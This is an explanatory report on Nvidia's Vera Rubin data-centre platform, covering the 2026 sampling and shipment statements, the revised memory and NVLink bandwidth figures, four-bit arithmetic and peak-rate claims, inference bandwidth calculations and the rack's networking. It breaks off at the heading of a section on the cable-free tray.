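# Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform from first customer samples to volume shipments

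## What Nvidia announced in February 2026

Vera Rubin, named after the astronomer, is a family of data-centre computers that Nvidia sells for training and running artificial intelligence models. It succeeds Blackwell, which Nvidia was selling in volume at the start of 2026. On Nvidia's quarterly earnings call on 25 February 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said that the company had shipped its first Vera Rubin samples to customers "earlier this week" and was still on track to begin production shipments in the second half of the year. The samples probably shipped on the Monday or Tuesday of that week, although some press reports give the date of the call, Wednesday 25 February.

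She reported the samples as a completed step and forecast the production shipments, a forecast that readers can now check. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported from South Korea that on 1 December 2026 Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month. Jensen Huang, who spoke on the February call as chief executive, resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia named Kress interim chief executive while she stayed on as finance chief.

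### The machines and the vocabulary

Nvidia's new platform combines a central processing unit (CPU) called Vera with a graphics processing unit (GPU) called Rubin. A CPU is the general-purpose chip that runs programs in an ordinary computer. A GPU does many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but language models also rely largely on multiplications that can run in parallel, so GPUs now do most AI computation. The CPUs next to them supply data and run everything else.

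Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by running it over large amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model to produce output for users. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, so operators tend to measure their output and costs in tokens. According to Reuters' *Nvidia says next-gen Rubin AI chips in full production* (2026), Nvidia dominates the market for training but faces far more competition in inference, both from Advanced Micro Devices and from customers such as Google that design their own chips. This is probably why much of what Nvidia has said about Vera Rubin concerns the cost of a token.

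A rack is a cabinet of computing equipment, in this case about the size of a large refrigerator. The main Vera Rubin product, the NVL72, puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs into one rack, mounted in removable drawers that engineers call compute trays. NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between chips, ties them together so that they work as a single computer. Huang put the commercial side of this bluntly on the February call: "We don't ship nodes of computers. We ship racks of computers." (A node is a single server.)

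The other four chips in the platform move data. They are an NVLink switch, a network adapter, a processor that handles storage and security tasks, and an Ethernet switch that links racks. Nvidia also planned a smaller product called the HGX Rubin NVL8, a board with eight Rubin GPUs for servers that use x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD. "Vera Rubin" in a news report can therefore mean a pair of chips, a rack, or the whole range, so a report that samples have shipped could refer to any of these.

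The rack version of Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, is called Grace Blackwell and pairs the GPUs with Grace, an earlier Nvidia CPU. Kress said that Grace Blackwell brought in roughly two-thirds of data-centre revenue in the quarter she was reporting. Total data-centre revenue was $62.3 billion, so Grace Blackwell systems earned a little over $40 billion in three months. Nvidia aims to introduce a new generation every year, so each one has to take over from a product still selling at that rate.

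### The call of 25 February

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so the February call covered the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, although fiscal 2027 had begun a month earlier. The third quarter of fiscal 2027, for example, ended on 25 October 2026.

Kress did not say whether "the second half of the year" meant the calendar year or Nvidia's fiscal year. In January, Nvidia had promised products in the second half of 2026, so the natural reading is July to December. The second half of fiscal 2027 runs from late July 2026 to late January 2027, so a first rack delivered in mid-January 2027 would have met only the fiscal deadline.

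Nvidia mentioned the samples only on the call, so checking what it said about them requires a transcript. Its written results of the same day listed the unveiling of the Rubin platform among the quarter's highlights but omitted the samples (NVIDIA, 2026). At the start of the call, Toshiya Hari of Nvidia's investor relations team gave the usual legal warning that actual results "may differ materially" from forward-looking statements. That warning applies to the production date but not to the samples, which Kress said had already shipped.

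Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked whether Rubin would speed up sales growth as Blackwell had. Kress answered that it was "too early yet" to determine how much Vera Rubin would contribute. She said the ramp (the gradual rise in output) would start in the second half, and that Nvidia would go on selling Blackwell alongside it. She said it was still unclear how soon Nvidia would be in the market and how soon customers could "stand that up" in their data centres. Racks need power, cooling and a network before they can run.

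Kress's other figures did not give a quantity for Rubin either. She expected growth to exceed what Nvidia had included in an earlier $500 billion revenue estimate, but that estimate combined Blackwell and Rubin. The February forecast thus gave a six-month window ending on 31 December but no quantity, so delivering a single rack in that period would strictly have met it.

### Samples, production and production shipments

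A sample is early hardware that a manufacturer sends to a customer or server maker for testing before selling the product in volume. The recipient uses it for qualification, the tests that a part or system must pass before the buyer accepts it for volume use. A production shipment is a delivery of finished systems for paid use. Williams writes in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp* that server makers begin integration and validation in earnest when samples arrive. In *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, Tom's Hardware expected deployment in the second half of 2026 or early 2027, once partners had qualified the platform. That range is slightly later than Kress's because deployment follows shipment.

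"Production" on its own is a much looser term. It means making goods for sale rather than for development, but a Vera Rubin rack is made in several stages. A factory makes the chips, the GPUs are joined to their memory, and server makers then build the trays and racks. Chips can be in production for months before anyone assembles a rack to sell.

On 5 January 2026, Huang unveiled the platform at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, and NVIDIA (2026) said in its press release that "NVIDIA Rubin is in full production". In the same sentence, it said partners' products would be available in the second half of the year. The phrase "full production" is confusing on its own because it suggests a product further along than one whose first samples, according to Kress, were going out seven weeks later.

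At the time, ServeTheHome (2026) pointed out that the hardware was not yet shipping and that the production ramp would not begin until the second half of the year. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) made the same point about the chips' release and called the early launch "an interesting marketing strategy". Reuters reported that Huang also said at the show that the chips were in "full production". He was more specific in remarks reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026), saying that all six chips were back from the manufacturers and that customers would soon be able to try them.

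A reasonable guess is that "full production", which Nvidia did not define, referred to the manufacture of chips. That would make the January and February statements consistent. The phrase cannot have meant that finished systems were shipping to customers. At the end of May, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production, which would be odd if it had already reached that state in January. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* added the word "again" to its headline. Nvidia was more candid in the fine print of the January release than in the main text, writing that many of the products "remain in various stages" and that it would offer them on a "when-and-if-available basis".

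In October 2025 Huang displayed a board with one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs and said that Rubin GPUs were back in the labs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025) took these to be the very first samples from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. They were early silicon for Nvidia's own engineers, not customer samples. By January AI companies were also testing the chips, but only inside Nvidia's labs, Nvidia executives told Reuters. In the last week of February Nvidia sent hardware to customers, who could begin to try it with their own equipment and software. This was a real step, but well short of what "full production" suggests.

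### Five further statements

Kress made five other statements on the call that bear on Vera Rubin:

- The platform will train mixture-of-experts models with one-fourth the number of GPUs that Blackwell needs.
- It will reduce the cost of inference tokens by up to ten times compared with Blackwell.
- Its modular, cable-free trays will make it more resilient than Blackwell and easier to service.
- Nvidia expects "every cloud model builder" to deploy it.
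- Supply of Nvidia's advanced architectures will stay tight.

The claims about training and token cost repeat the January press release almost unchanged, so the samples added no evidence for them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. When the experts are on different GPUs, data constantly moves between chips, and connection speed can matter as much as arithmetic speed. Nvidia therefore presents its new version of NVLink as a requirement for large mixture-of-experts models. The training claim does not cover models that use all their parameters for every token.

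By Kress's comparison, a training run that needed 1,000 Blackwell GPUs would need 250 Rubin GPUs. Cost and electricity use might not fall by as much, since a Rubin GPU may well cost more and draw more power than a Blackwell one. Kress did not say which model the comparison was based on or how long the training run was.

Kress claimed an improvement of "up to" ten times in the cost per token, so a threefold improvement, which would cut that cost by two-thirds, would still be consistent with her claim. According to Reuters, Huang said in January that the performance results relied on a proprietary kind of data, which Nvidia hoped the rest of the industry would adopt. He said this was how Rubin could make such a large step with only 1.6 times the number of transistors. Kress did not mention this condition. Customers whose models do not suit that format would presumably gain less.

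Kress credited the trays with improving both resilience and servicing but gave no figure. In January, NVIDIA had credited them with "up to 18x faster assembly and servicing than Blackwell". For resilience, the ability to keep working when a part fails, the January release also pointed to health checks and fault-tolerance features that run across the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink. It seems likelier that the trays mainly shorten repairs and that these features do more to prevent stoppages.

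The prediction about customers is imprecise because "cloud model builder" is not an established category. Answering Rasgon later in the call, Kress said that Nvidia expected "pretty much every single customer" to buy Vera Rubin, which covers more companies and allows for exceptions. The January release gave her some support, listing Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the expected adopters, along with Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. On the call, Huang said that Meta was deploying millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and that Anthropic would train and run its models on both generations. But these were plans, and even limited adoption would satisfy the prediction. Google, for example, could install Vera Rubin racks for its cloud customers and still run its own models on its own chips.

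When Kress discussed supply, she referred to "advanced architectures", which would include Blackwell, rather than to Vera Rubin specifically. She said that even Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and much of the six-year-old Ampere generation were sold out in the cloud. Nvidia was buying as if it expected shortages. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's supply-related commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter, and Kress said that the company had secured inventory and capacity further ahead than usual. The total does not show how much of this was for Vera Rubin, and Nvidia had not necessarily received the parts it had committed to buy. Predictions of scarcity also give customers a reason to order early, so Nvidia could benefit from making them.

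### What Nvidia did not disclose

When she announced the samples, Kress did not say who had received them, how many Nvidia had sent, or whether they were loose chips, compute trays or complete racks. The type of sample matters most for judging how far the work had come. A customer's engineers can start adapting software with a chip on a test board, but they need a full rack to test whether 72 GPUs work together under load and whether the cooling is sufficient.

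Several reports added details that Kress had not given. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Ships First Vera Rubin VR200 AI Rack Samples to Customers* says Nvidia confirmed that rack samples had shipped, which goes beyond Kress's words. Tom's Hardware was more careful. It expected different partners to get different parts of the platform, with some getting whole racks and server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro and Wistron getting silicon as well. This is plausible, since a company writing software and a company building cabinets need different things. Williams attributes much the same arrangement to Nvidia, but nothing in Kress's prepared remarks supports this. Tom's Hardware also repeated a market rumour, labelled as such, that Nvidia meant to supply fully assembled compute trays and leave server makers little to design.

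Nvidia was more open later in the year. On 27 August, NVIDIA (2026) publicised Buck's visit to Amazon Web Services in Seattle, where he handed two named executives their company's "first Vera CPU Server and Vera Rubin GPU". Taken literally, this would mean that Amazon, one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's hardware, was not among the recipients in February. But a staged handover is poor evidence about engineering samples, and Amazon's engineers may have had test hardware long before then.

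Tom's Hardware wrote that the start of sampling "almost certainly" meant that Nvidia had frozen the performance and power figures, and Williams wrote that such a milestone "typically" signals this. The inference is reasonable, because customers cannot plan power and cooling around figures that keep changing, but it rests on industry habit. Kress did not say whether the figures were final when announcing the samples. Tom's Hardware also left open whether Nvidia had raised the GPU's performance before fixing it. Nvidia's only statement on the point was the standard notice at the end of the January release, which reserved the right to change specifications without notice.

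## How to read the specifications of the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU

In late October 2026, Nvidia lowered the Rubin GPU's published memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), and its NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU. The February inference that the figures were fixed once sampling began was wrong, at least for the published figures. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) treated the change as a retreat. According to Nvidia, as relayed in TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), the old numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. The two accounts are compatible, since a company has little reason to advertise less than its hardware can do.

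Core counts and memory capacities are the easiest specifications to interpret. Peak rates need more care because engineers calculate them from the chip's design, and real programs come near them only under certain conditions. Multiples such as "5x Blackwell" need the most care because they depend on the version of Blackwell and on the conditions for both chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical write-up that appeared six days after the January launch, labels each number as a product specification, an Nvidia claim or a hypothesis, which is a good habit for readers to copy.

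### The Vera CPU

Vera has 88 cores, the parts of a CPU that can each run a program on their own. Grace, the CPU in the Blackwell racks, has 72 Neoverse V2 cores, designed by the British company Arm. For Vera, Nvidia designed its own core, Olympus. Olympus keeps Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that software can give a chip, so existing Linux distributions and AI frameworks run on it unmodified, according to Nvidia's technical article on the platform.

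An Olympus core can decode ten instructions at a time, and its predictor guesses which way a program will go at each decision so the core does not have to wait to find out. Tom's Hardware considered the chip's layout more significant. All 88 cores sit on one piece of silicon, or die, and share a cache (a small, fast store for data in use), so no core has to fetch cached data from another die. Nvidia moved the memory controllers and the input and output circuits to separate small chips, which ServeTheHome noted was a first for Nvidia's CPUs.

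Each of Vera's 88 cores runs two threads, or streams of instructions, so the CPU appears to software as 176 processors. Nvidia physically divides each core between its two threads and calls this spatial multithreading, whereas on many CPUs the threads take turns using the same parts of a core. Nvidia's approach should make speeds more predictable, but the 176 threads still run on only 88 cores.

| | Grace | Vera |
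|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 Arm Neoverse V2 | 88 Nvidia Olympus |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| Private (L2) cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared (L3) cache | 114 MB | 164 MB (162 MB in January) |
| Memory capacity | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 512 GB/s | up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to GPUs, both directions together | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

From Grace to Vera, the number of cores rose by only 22%, while memory grew much more. Bandwidth per core works out to about 7 GB/s for Grace and 13.6 GB/s for Vera, which Nvidia's product brief rounds to "up to 14". The listed size of the shared cache changed slightly, from 162 MB in the January article to 164 MB in Nvidia's current table.

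The words "up to" matter most for memory capacity. Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory, on removable modules, so Nvidia can install less than the maximum. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* cites an industry analysis from July suggesting that racks might ship with 96 GB modules, which would put them below the listed maximum. Nvidia had not confirmed this. A buyer should ask for the capacity of the rack on offer rather than rely on the specification sheet.

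Vera connects to its two Rubin GPUs through NVLink-C2C, the chip-to-chip version of NVLink. Programs can treat CPU and GPU memory as a single pool, which helps when a model's working data doesn't fit in GPU memory, but the GPUs can read their own memory much faster than the CPU's. The link's 1.8 TB/s counts traffic in both directions, so about 0.9 TB/s can flow from the CPU to the two GPUs. The GPUs' own memory supplies a combined 38.4 TB/s, more than 40 times as much. CPU memory is therefore suited to data that the GPUs need only occasionally, not data that they need for every token.

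### Why agents need CPUs

Nvidia promotes the new CPU mainly for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to work through a task. For example, the model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. GPUs run the model, but compiling code, running tests, searching files and loading web pages are ordinary CPU work. These jobs consist of many short steps that depend on one another, so a GPU's thousands of parallel arithmetic units do little to speed them up.

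The model often has to wait for the result. If an agent spends ten seconds generating text and ten seconds running tests on a CPU, a GPU twice as fast would cut the total from 20 seconds to 15, and no GPU could bring it below ten. An operator serving thousands of agents also needs enough cores to run their jobs side by side. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, which carries text from an Nvidia white paper, calls the work "latency-sensitive, and highly concurrent", meaning that each job should finish quickly and very many run at once. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, adds to the load because CPUs often run and score the attempts.

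Operators usually want to run each agent's code in a sandbox, a closed environment in which faulty code cannot damage anything else. Nvidia sells a separate rack of 256 Vera CPUs for this purpose and says it supports more than 22,500 sandboxes at once. That figure is probably a core count rather than a performance result, since 256 CPUs with 88 cores each have 22,528 cores, or one per sandbox. The 36 CPUs in an NVL72 have 3,168 cores, or 44 for each GPU, but these CPUs already schedule jobs and route data for the GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) explains.

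Agents do need CPU capacity, but Nvidia, which sells Vera, makes the further claim that they need Vera specifically. Nvidia also offers the eight-GPU NVL8 with x86 processors.

### The Rubin GPU

Nvidia counts a package of several chips as one Rubin GPU. Two of the chips are compute dies, which TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre process. Each is about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. Together they have 336 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in Blackwell's two dies. The GPU has 224 streaming multiprocessors, which are roughly equivalent to a CPU's cores. These contain 896 Tensor Cores in total, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of this kind.

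Each GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, the fast memory that holds the model while it runs, beside its compute dies. Each stack holds 36 GB, for a total of 288 GB. Nvidia's product page lists 12 chips per GPU. The memory stacks and two compute dies account for ten, and the other two are presumably the small chips that the research firm SemiAnalysis describes, one for the link to Vera and one for NVLink.

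When Nvidia published detailed specifications for Rubin in March 2025, it called the rack NVL144, the name used throughout Wccftech's report from that time. The 144 counted GPU dies, while the 72 in today's name counts packages of two dies each, so the number of dies in the rack has not changed.

### Four-bit numbers and peak rates

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so four bits allow only 16 patterns. Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The available values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. These would be too coarse by themselves, so each group of 16 numbers also shares a scale factor. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.03, dividing it by a scale factor of 0.005 gives 6. A parameter of 0.012 in the same group becomes 2.4, which the format has to round to 2. Multiplying by the scale factor then gives 0.010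 instead of the original 0.012.

Language models tolerate a surprising amount of such rounding, but there is a limit, so developers have to test whether their model still answers as well. In return, a four-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and circuits that multiply numbers with fewer bits need less space and power. The table below shows how much the peak rate depends on the format. Rates are in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second.

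| Number format | Bits | Peak rate of one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, sparse ("inference") | 4 | 50 PFLOPS |
| NVFP4, dense ("training") | 4 | 35 PFLOPS |
| FP8 or FP6, dense | 8 or 6 | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| INT8 (whole numbers) | 8 | 0.25 PFLOPS |
| FP16 or BF16, dense | 16 | 4 PFLOPS |
| FP32 | 32 | 0.13 PFLOPS |
| FP64 | 64 | 0.033 PFLOPS |

Rubin can reach at most 4 PFLOPS on a model that uses 16-bit numbers, less than a tenth of the advertised 50. It handles eight-bit floating-point numbers 70 times faster than eight-bit whole numbers (INT8), so a customer with an older model compressed to INT8 would benefit from converting it to floating point.

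The sparse and dense labels matter just as much. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a chip that can detect zeros can skip those multiplications, and a sparse figure counts them as done. Nvidia's product page marks the 50 PFLOPS as a "sparse specification", and Tom's Hardware and Jon Peddie Research also report it as sparse. Nvidia's January article was less clear. It attributed the figure to "adaptive compression" in the Transformer Engine, the part of the GPU that manages low-precision arithmetic, and its footnote did not use the word sparse.

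The dense rate of 35 PFLOPS assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia lists it under training, but inference on data without usable zeros should also top out at about 35 PFLOPS. The training figure assumes that developers train in four bits. Those who prefer eight bits for accuracy have a ceiling of 17.5 PFLOPS. Every rate in the table also assumes that the data is already on the chip and that the arithmetic units are never idle.

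Rubin is slower than Blackwell at ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, with 33 trillion operations per second against 40 trillion. Nvidia also quotes 200 trillion for 64-bit matrix work, up from 150 trillion, but Rubin reaches that figure by emulation, combining several passes of low-precision arithmetic into one precise result. A simulation that spends little time on matrix multiplication would not benefit.

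### Which Blackwell, and which Rubin

Nvidia sold two main versions of Grace Blackwell, the GB200 and the later GB300. In Nvidia's comparisons, "Blackwell" usually means the GB200. The product page names the GB200 NVL72, and the memory ratio also fits the GB200. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin Is The Most Advanced AI Platform On The Planet* gives Nvidia's figure of 1.5 times the memory capacity, and Rubin's 288 GB is 1.5 times the 192 GB that TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* lists for the GB200. The GB300 already had 288 GB per GPU, so Rubin has the same memory capacity as that version.

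| Per GPU | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin, March 2025 | Rubin, January 2026 | Rubin, after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 8 TB/s | 13 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Four-bit inference peak | 10 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS |
| Four-bit training peak | 10 PFLOPS | – | 35 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |
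| NVLink, both directions together | 1.8 TB/s | about 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

The claim of five times Blackwell's inference performance comes from dividing Rubin's 50 PFLOPS by Blackwell's 10. Nvidia quotes dense rates for training and gives Blackwell the same 10 PFLOPS there, so Blackwell's inference figure is presumably dense and Rubin's sparse. The like-for-like gain is 3.5 times. In 2025 Nvidia put Rubin's four-bit inference rate at 3.3 times that of the GB300, which implies about 15 PFLOPS per GB300 GPU. If that is also a dense rate, the like-for-like gain over the GB300 is about 2.3 times.

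The choice of version also affects the claim that Rubin needs only a quarter as many GPUs for training. Nvidia's product page gives details that Kress left out on the February call. Nvidia labels the figure a projection, which compares Rubin with the GB200 for training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Dense four-bit arithmetic became only 3.5 times faster, so a fourfold saving must also come from something else, such as faster memory or communication. Nvidia has since lowered its figures for both, from nearly triple the GB200's memory bandwidth to 2.4 times, and from double its NVLink bandwidth to 1.7 times.

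The October revision did not change the main arithmetic rates. The NVFP4 and FP8 rates on the earlier sheet, which Wccftech reproduced, match those on Nvidia's page today. TecStudio reports a small cut in four-bit training performance, from 280 to 270 PFLOPS, but this must refer to the NVL8 and not to the rack, because 280 is eight times the 35 PFLOPS of a single GPU. One figure, the bandwidth of each GPU's connection to the network outside the rack, rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s.

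### Deriving the memory bandwidth

A reader can check the most important of the revised figures with a pocket calculator. Each HBM4 stack has an interface 2,048 bits wide, which means 2,048 data pins that each carry one bit at a time. Eight stacks have 16,384 such pins. Multiplying by the data rate of a pin, in gigabits per second (Gb/s), gives the total in bits, and dividing by eight converts it to bytes:

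8 stacks × 2,048 pins × 9.375 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 19,200 GB/s = 19.2 TB/s

The result matches Nvidia's figure exactly, but this is weak confirmation because the pin rate was probably calculated from that figure. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the rate as 9.375 Gb/s, which is exactly the result of working backwards from 19.2 TB/s.

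Older reports allow a better test of the method. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims* gives 2.56 TB/s for one stack at 10 Gb/s per pin, so eight stacks should reach 20.48 TB/s. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported 20.5 TB/s for Rubin at that pin rate. According to Wccftech, the memory maker Micron advertised stacks of up to 2.8 TB/s, or 22.4 TB/s for eight, just above Nvidia's old target.

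The same calculation shows how ambitious that target was. The industry standard for HBM4 specifies 8 Gb/s per pin, which would give Rubin 16.4 TB/s. The 13 TB/s that Nvidia gave in March 2025 needed only about 6.3 Gb/s. Nvidia then asked its suppliers for much faster memory. SemiAnalysis says it did so to catch up with AMD's competing MI450. The 22 TB/s that Nvidia announced in January needed about 10.7 Gb/s. SemiAnalysis doubted that the suppliers would manage this and expected the first shipments to be nearer 20 TB/s, which was close. The shipped figure is 13% below the January target but 48% above the March 2025 figure, and it still needs memory faster than the standard requires.

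The per-GPU bandwidth is more precise than the rack total, which is rounded, so it is the better figure to use. Seventy-two GPUs at 19.2 TB/s make 1,382 TB/s, but Nvidia's page lists 1,400. The old total of 1,580 was also rounded. This is why TecStudio reports a drop of 12.7% for the GPU and 11.4% for the rack, even though the rack total is the sum of the GPU figures.

That figure does not apply to the NVL8. ServerNews reports that the revised eight-GPU board has 2 TB of HBM4 instead of 2.3 TB, and 130 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 176 TB/s, or roughly 250 GB and 16 TB/s per GPU. Seven stacks of 36 GB would total 252 GB, so these boards may use GPUs with one stack disabled, but that is a guess. The amount of memory on a Rubin GPU can therefore differ noticeably between products.

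### Why bandwidth limits inference

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. For every token, the GPU has to multiply by all the parameters the model uses for that token, called the active parameters. The on-chip caches are far too small to hold these parameters, so the GPU has to read them from HBM4 each time.

Take a model with 40 billion active parameters stored in four bits, or half a byte, each. The GPU must read 20 GB per token. At 19.2 TB/s it can do so 960 times a second:

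19,200 GB/s ÷ 20 GB per token = 960 tokens per second

This is the maximum speed for a single user on one GPU. The actual speed will be lower, partly because memory never sustains its peak rate and partly because the scale factors add half a bit per parameter. They raise the amount of data read per token to 22.5 GB, which lowers the maximum to about 850 tokens per second. Without the scale factors, the calculation would have given 1,100 tokens per second with the bandwidth Nvidia announced in January, and it gives 400 for a GB200 GPU.

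Meanwhile, the arithmetic units are almost idle. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so 960 tokens per second need 0.077 PFLOPS, or 0.2% of the dense peak. Doubling the peak rate would not speed up generation for this user, while the cut in bandwidth slows it by the full 13%. Some software exceeds this ceiling by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token.

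Similarly, when the GPU serves many users together, it reads each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. If it had to read only the parameters, it could give 100 users 960 tokens per second each, or 96,000 in total. The arithmetic units would reach their dense peak and become the bottleneck at about 456 users, compared with about 313 for the GB200. Rubin needs larger batches to keep busy because its arithmetic has sped up more than its memory.

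But for each conversation, the GPU also keeps a separate key-value cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache's size depends on the model and grows with the length of the conversation. The table below assumes that each user's cache is 1 GB, that the GPU reads all of it for each new token, and that the model uses the same 40 billion parameters for every token.

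| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 GB | 914 | 914 |
| 10 | 30 GB | 640 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 120 GB | 160 | 16,000 |
| 268 | 288 GB | 67 | 17,900 |

Going from one user to ten multiplies the total token rate by seven and slows each user by less than a third. Going from 100 to 268 adds only 12% to the total and slows each user by more than half, and at 268 the memory is full. Even then, the GPU uses about 4% of its dense peak for the model's parameters. Operators must therefore choose between fast answers and cheap tokens, and a quoted token rate means little without the number of users and the length of their conversations.

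Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from small batches, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Suppose the 40 billion active parameters belong to a model with 400 billion in total, or 200 GB. A large batch will use nearly all of them, and reading 200 GB takes about 10 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most 96 tokens per second, not counting the time the GPU needs to read any caches. A hundred users would together receive ten times as many tokens per second as one user alone, but each would get a tenth of the speed.

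The arithmetic rates matter much more when the GPU reads a prompt, because it has all of the prompt's tokens from the start and can process thousands of them each time it reads the parameters. The same is true of training. Nvidia's product range reflects this difference. In March 2026 the company added the Groq 3, a chip for the token-by-token part of inference, and kept Rubin for processing prompts. Tom's Hardware puts the Groq 3's bandwidth at about 80 TB/s, four times that of a Rubin GPU, but the chip has only about 500 MB of memory, so it would take 40 of them just to hold the 20 GB in the example.

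An operator can also split a model across several Rubin GPUs, so that each reads only its own share of the parameters. Two GPUs could in principle raise the single-user ceiling from 960 to 1,920 tokens per second, but they have to exchange intermediate results many times per token. The time this takes depends on NVLink, the other connection that Nvidia slowed in October.

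## Installing a rack and supplying its power and cooling

The basic unit of an NVL72 is a circuit board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. Each compute tray holds two of these boards, so the rack's 18 compute trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine other trays each hold four NVLink switch chips. Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays.

### Why the GPUs work as one machine

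The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Nvidia used in its training comparison, takes up about 5.6 TB in four-bit form, including the scale factors. That would almost fill the memory of 20 Rubin GPUs, and serving users requires more.

GPUs that share a model often have to wait for one another, and that idle time costs money. If they divide up a matrix multiplication, each GPU may have only part of each sum, and none can continue until they have added the parts together. Mixture-of-experts models also require data to move between experts on different GPUs.

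A Rubin GPU can exchange data at 3 TB/s with the rest of its rack over NVLink, but at only 0.45 TB/s with other racks, so operators try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2026), every GPU connects to every switch chip, so data crosses only one switch between any two GPUs. The switches can also add up partial sums themselves, which Nvidia says cuts the traffic for that step by up to half.

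Nvidia raised the speed of these connections without adding cables. Each pair of wires now carries signals in both directions at once, and the circuit at each end subtracts its own outgoing signal to recover the incoming one. Chu and colleagues say a Blackwell rack has about 5,000 copper cables and estimate that doubling the bandwidth with the old method would have taken 10,000. However, even a slight timing error in the subtraction can break the link. This may have contributed to the cut in NVLink bandwidth in October, but that is a guess.

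### What each network chip does

| Chip | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 switch | Switch trays, 36 per rack | Connects the GPUs within a rack |
| ConnectX-9 | Compute trays, eight per tray | Connects the rack to the outside network, at 800 Gb/s per chip |
| BlueField-4 | Compute trays, one per tray | Runs the operator's storage, security and network software |
| Spectrum-6 | Separate network equipment | Passes Ethernet traffic between racks, at up to 102.4 Tb/s |

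Data going from a GPU to another rack passes through the Vera CPU to a ConnectX-9 adapter, then to a switch such as Spectrum-6. AI programs tend to make thousands of GPUs send data at the same moment, which would fill the switches' queues, so ConnectX-9 slows the senders before the queues build up.

BlueField-4 combines a 64-core Grace CPU with a ConnectX-9 chip. A cloud company can run its own software on it instead of on the CPUs it rents to customers. The part is expensive, and Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace it with their own design or a plain ConnectX-9.

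Some versions of Spectrum-6 convert electrical signals to light inside the chip package instead of in separate plug-in modules. Nvidia claims this improves the network's power efficiency about fivefold. For one large cluster of NVL8 servers, Chu and colleagues calculate a saving of only about 1% of total power, because the servers use most of it.

Buyers do not have to use Ethernet or Nvidia's switches. According to Converge Digest, the cloud company CoreWeave supports both Spectrum-X Ethernet and InfiniBand, another type of network that Nvidia sells. Chu and colleagues expected Meta to connect its Vera Rubin racks only through switches based on Broadcom chips. In October, however, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Meta was adopting Spectrum-6.

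### The cable-free tray

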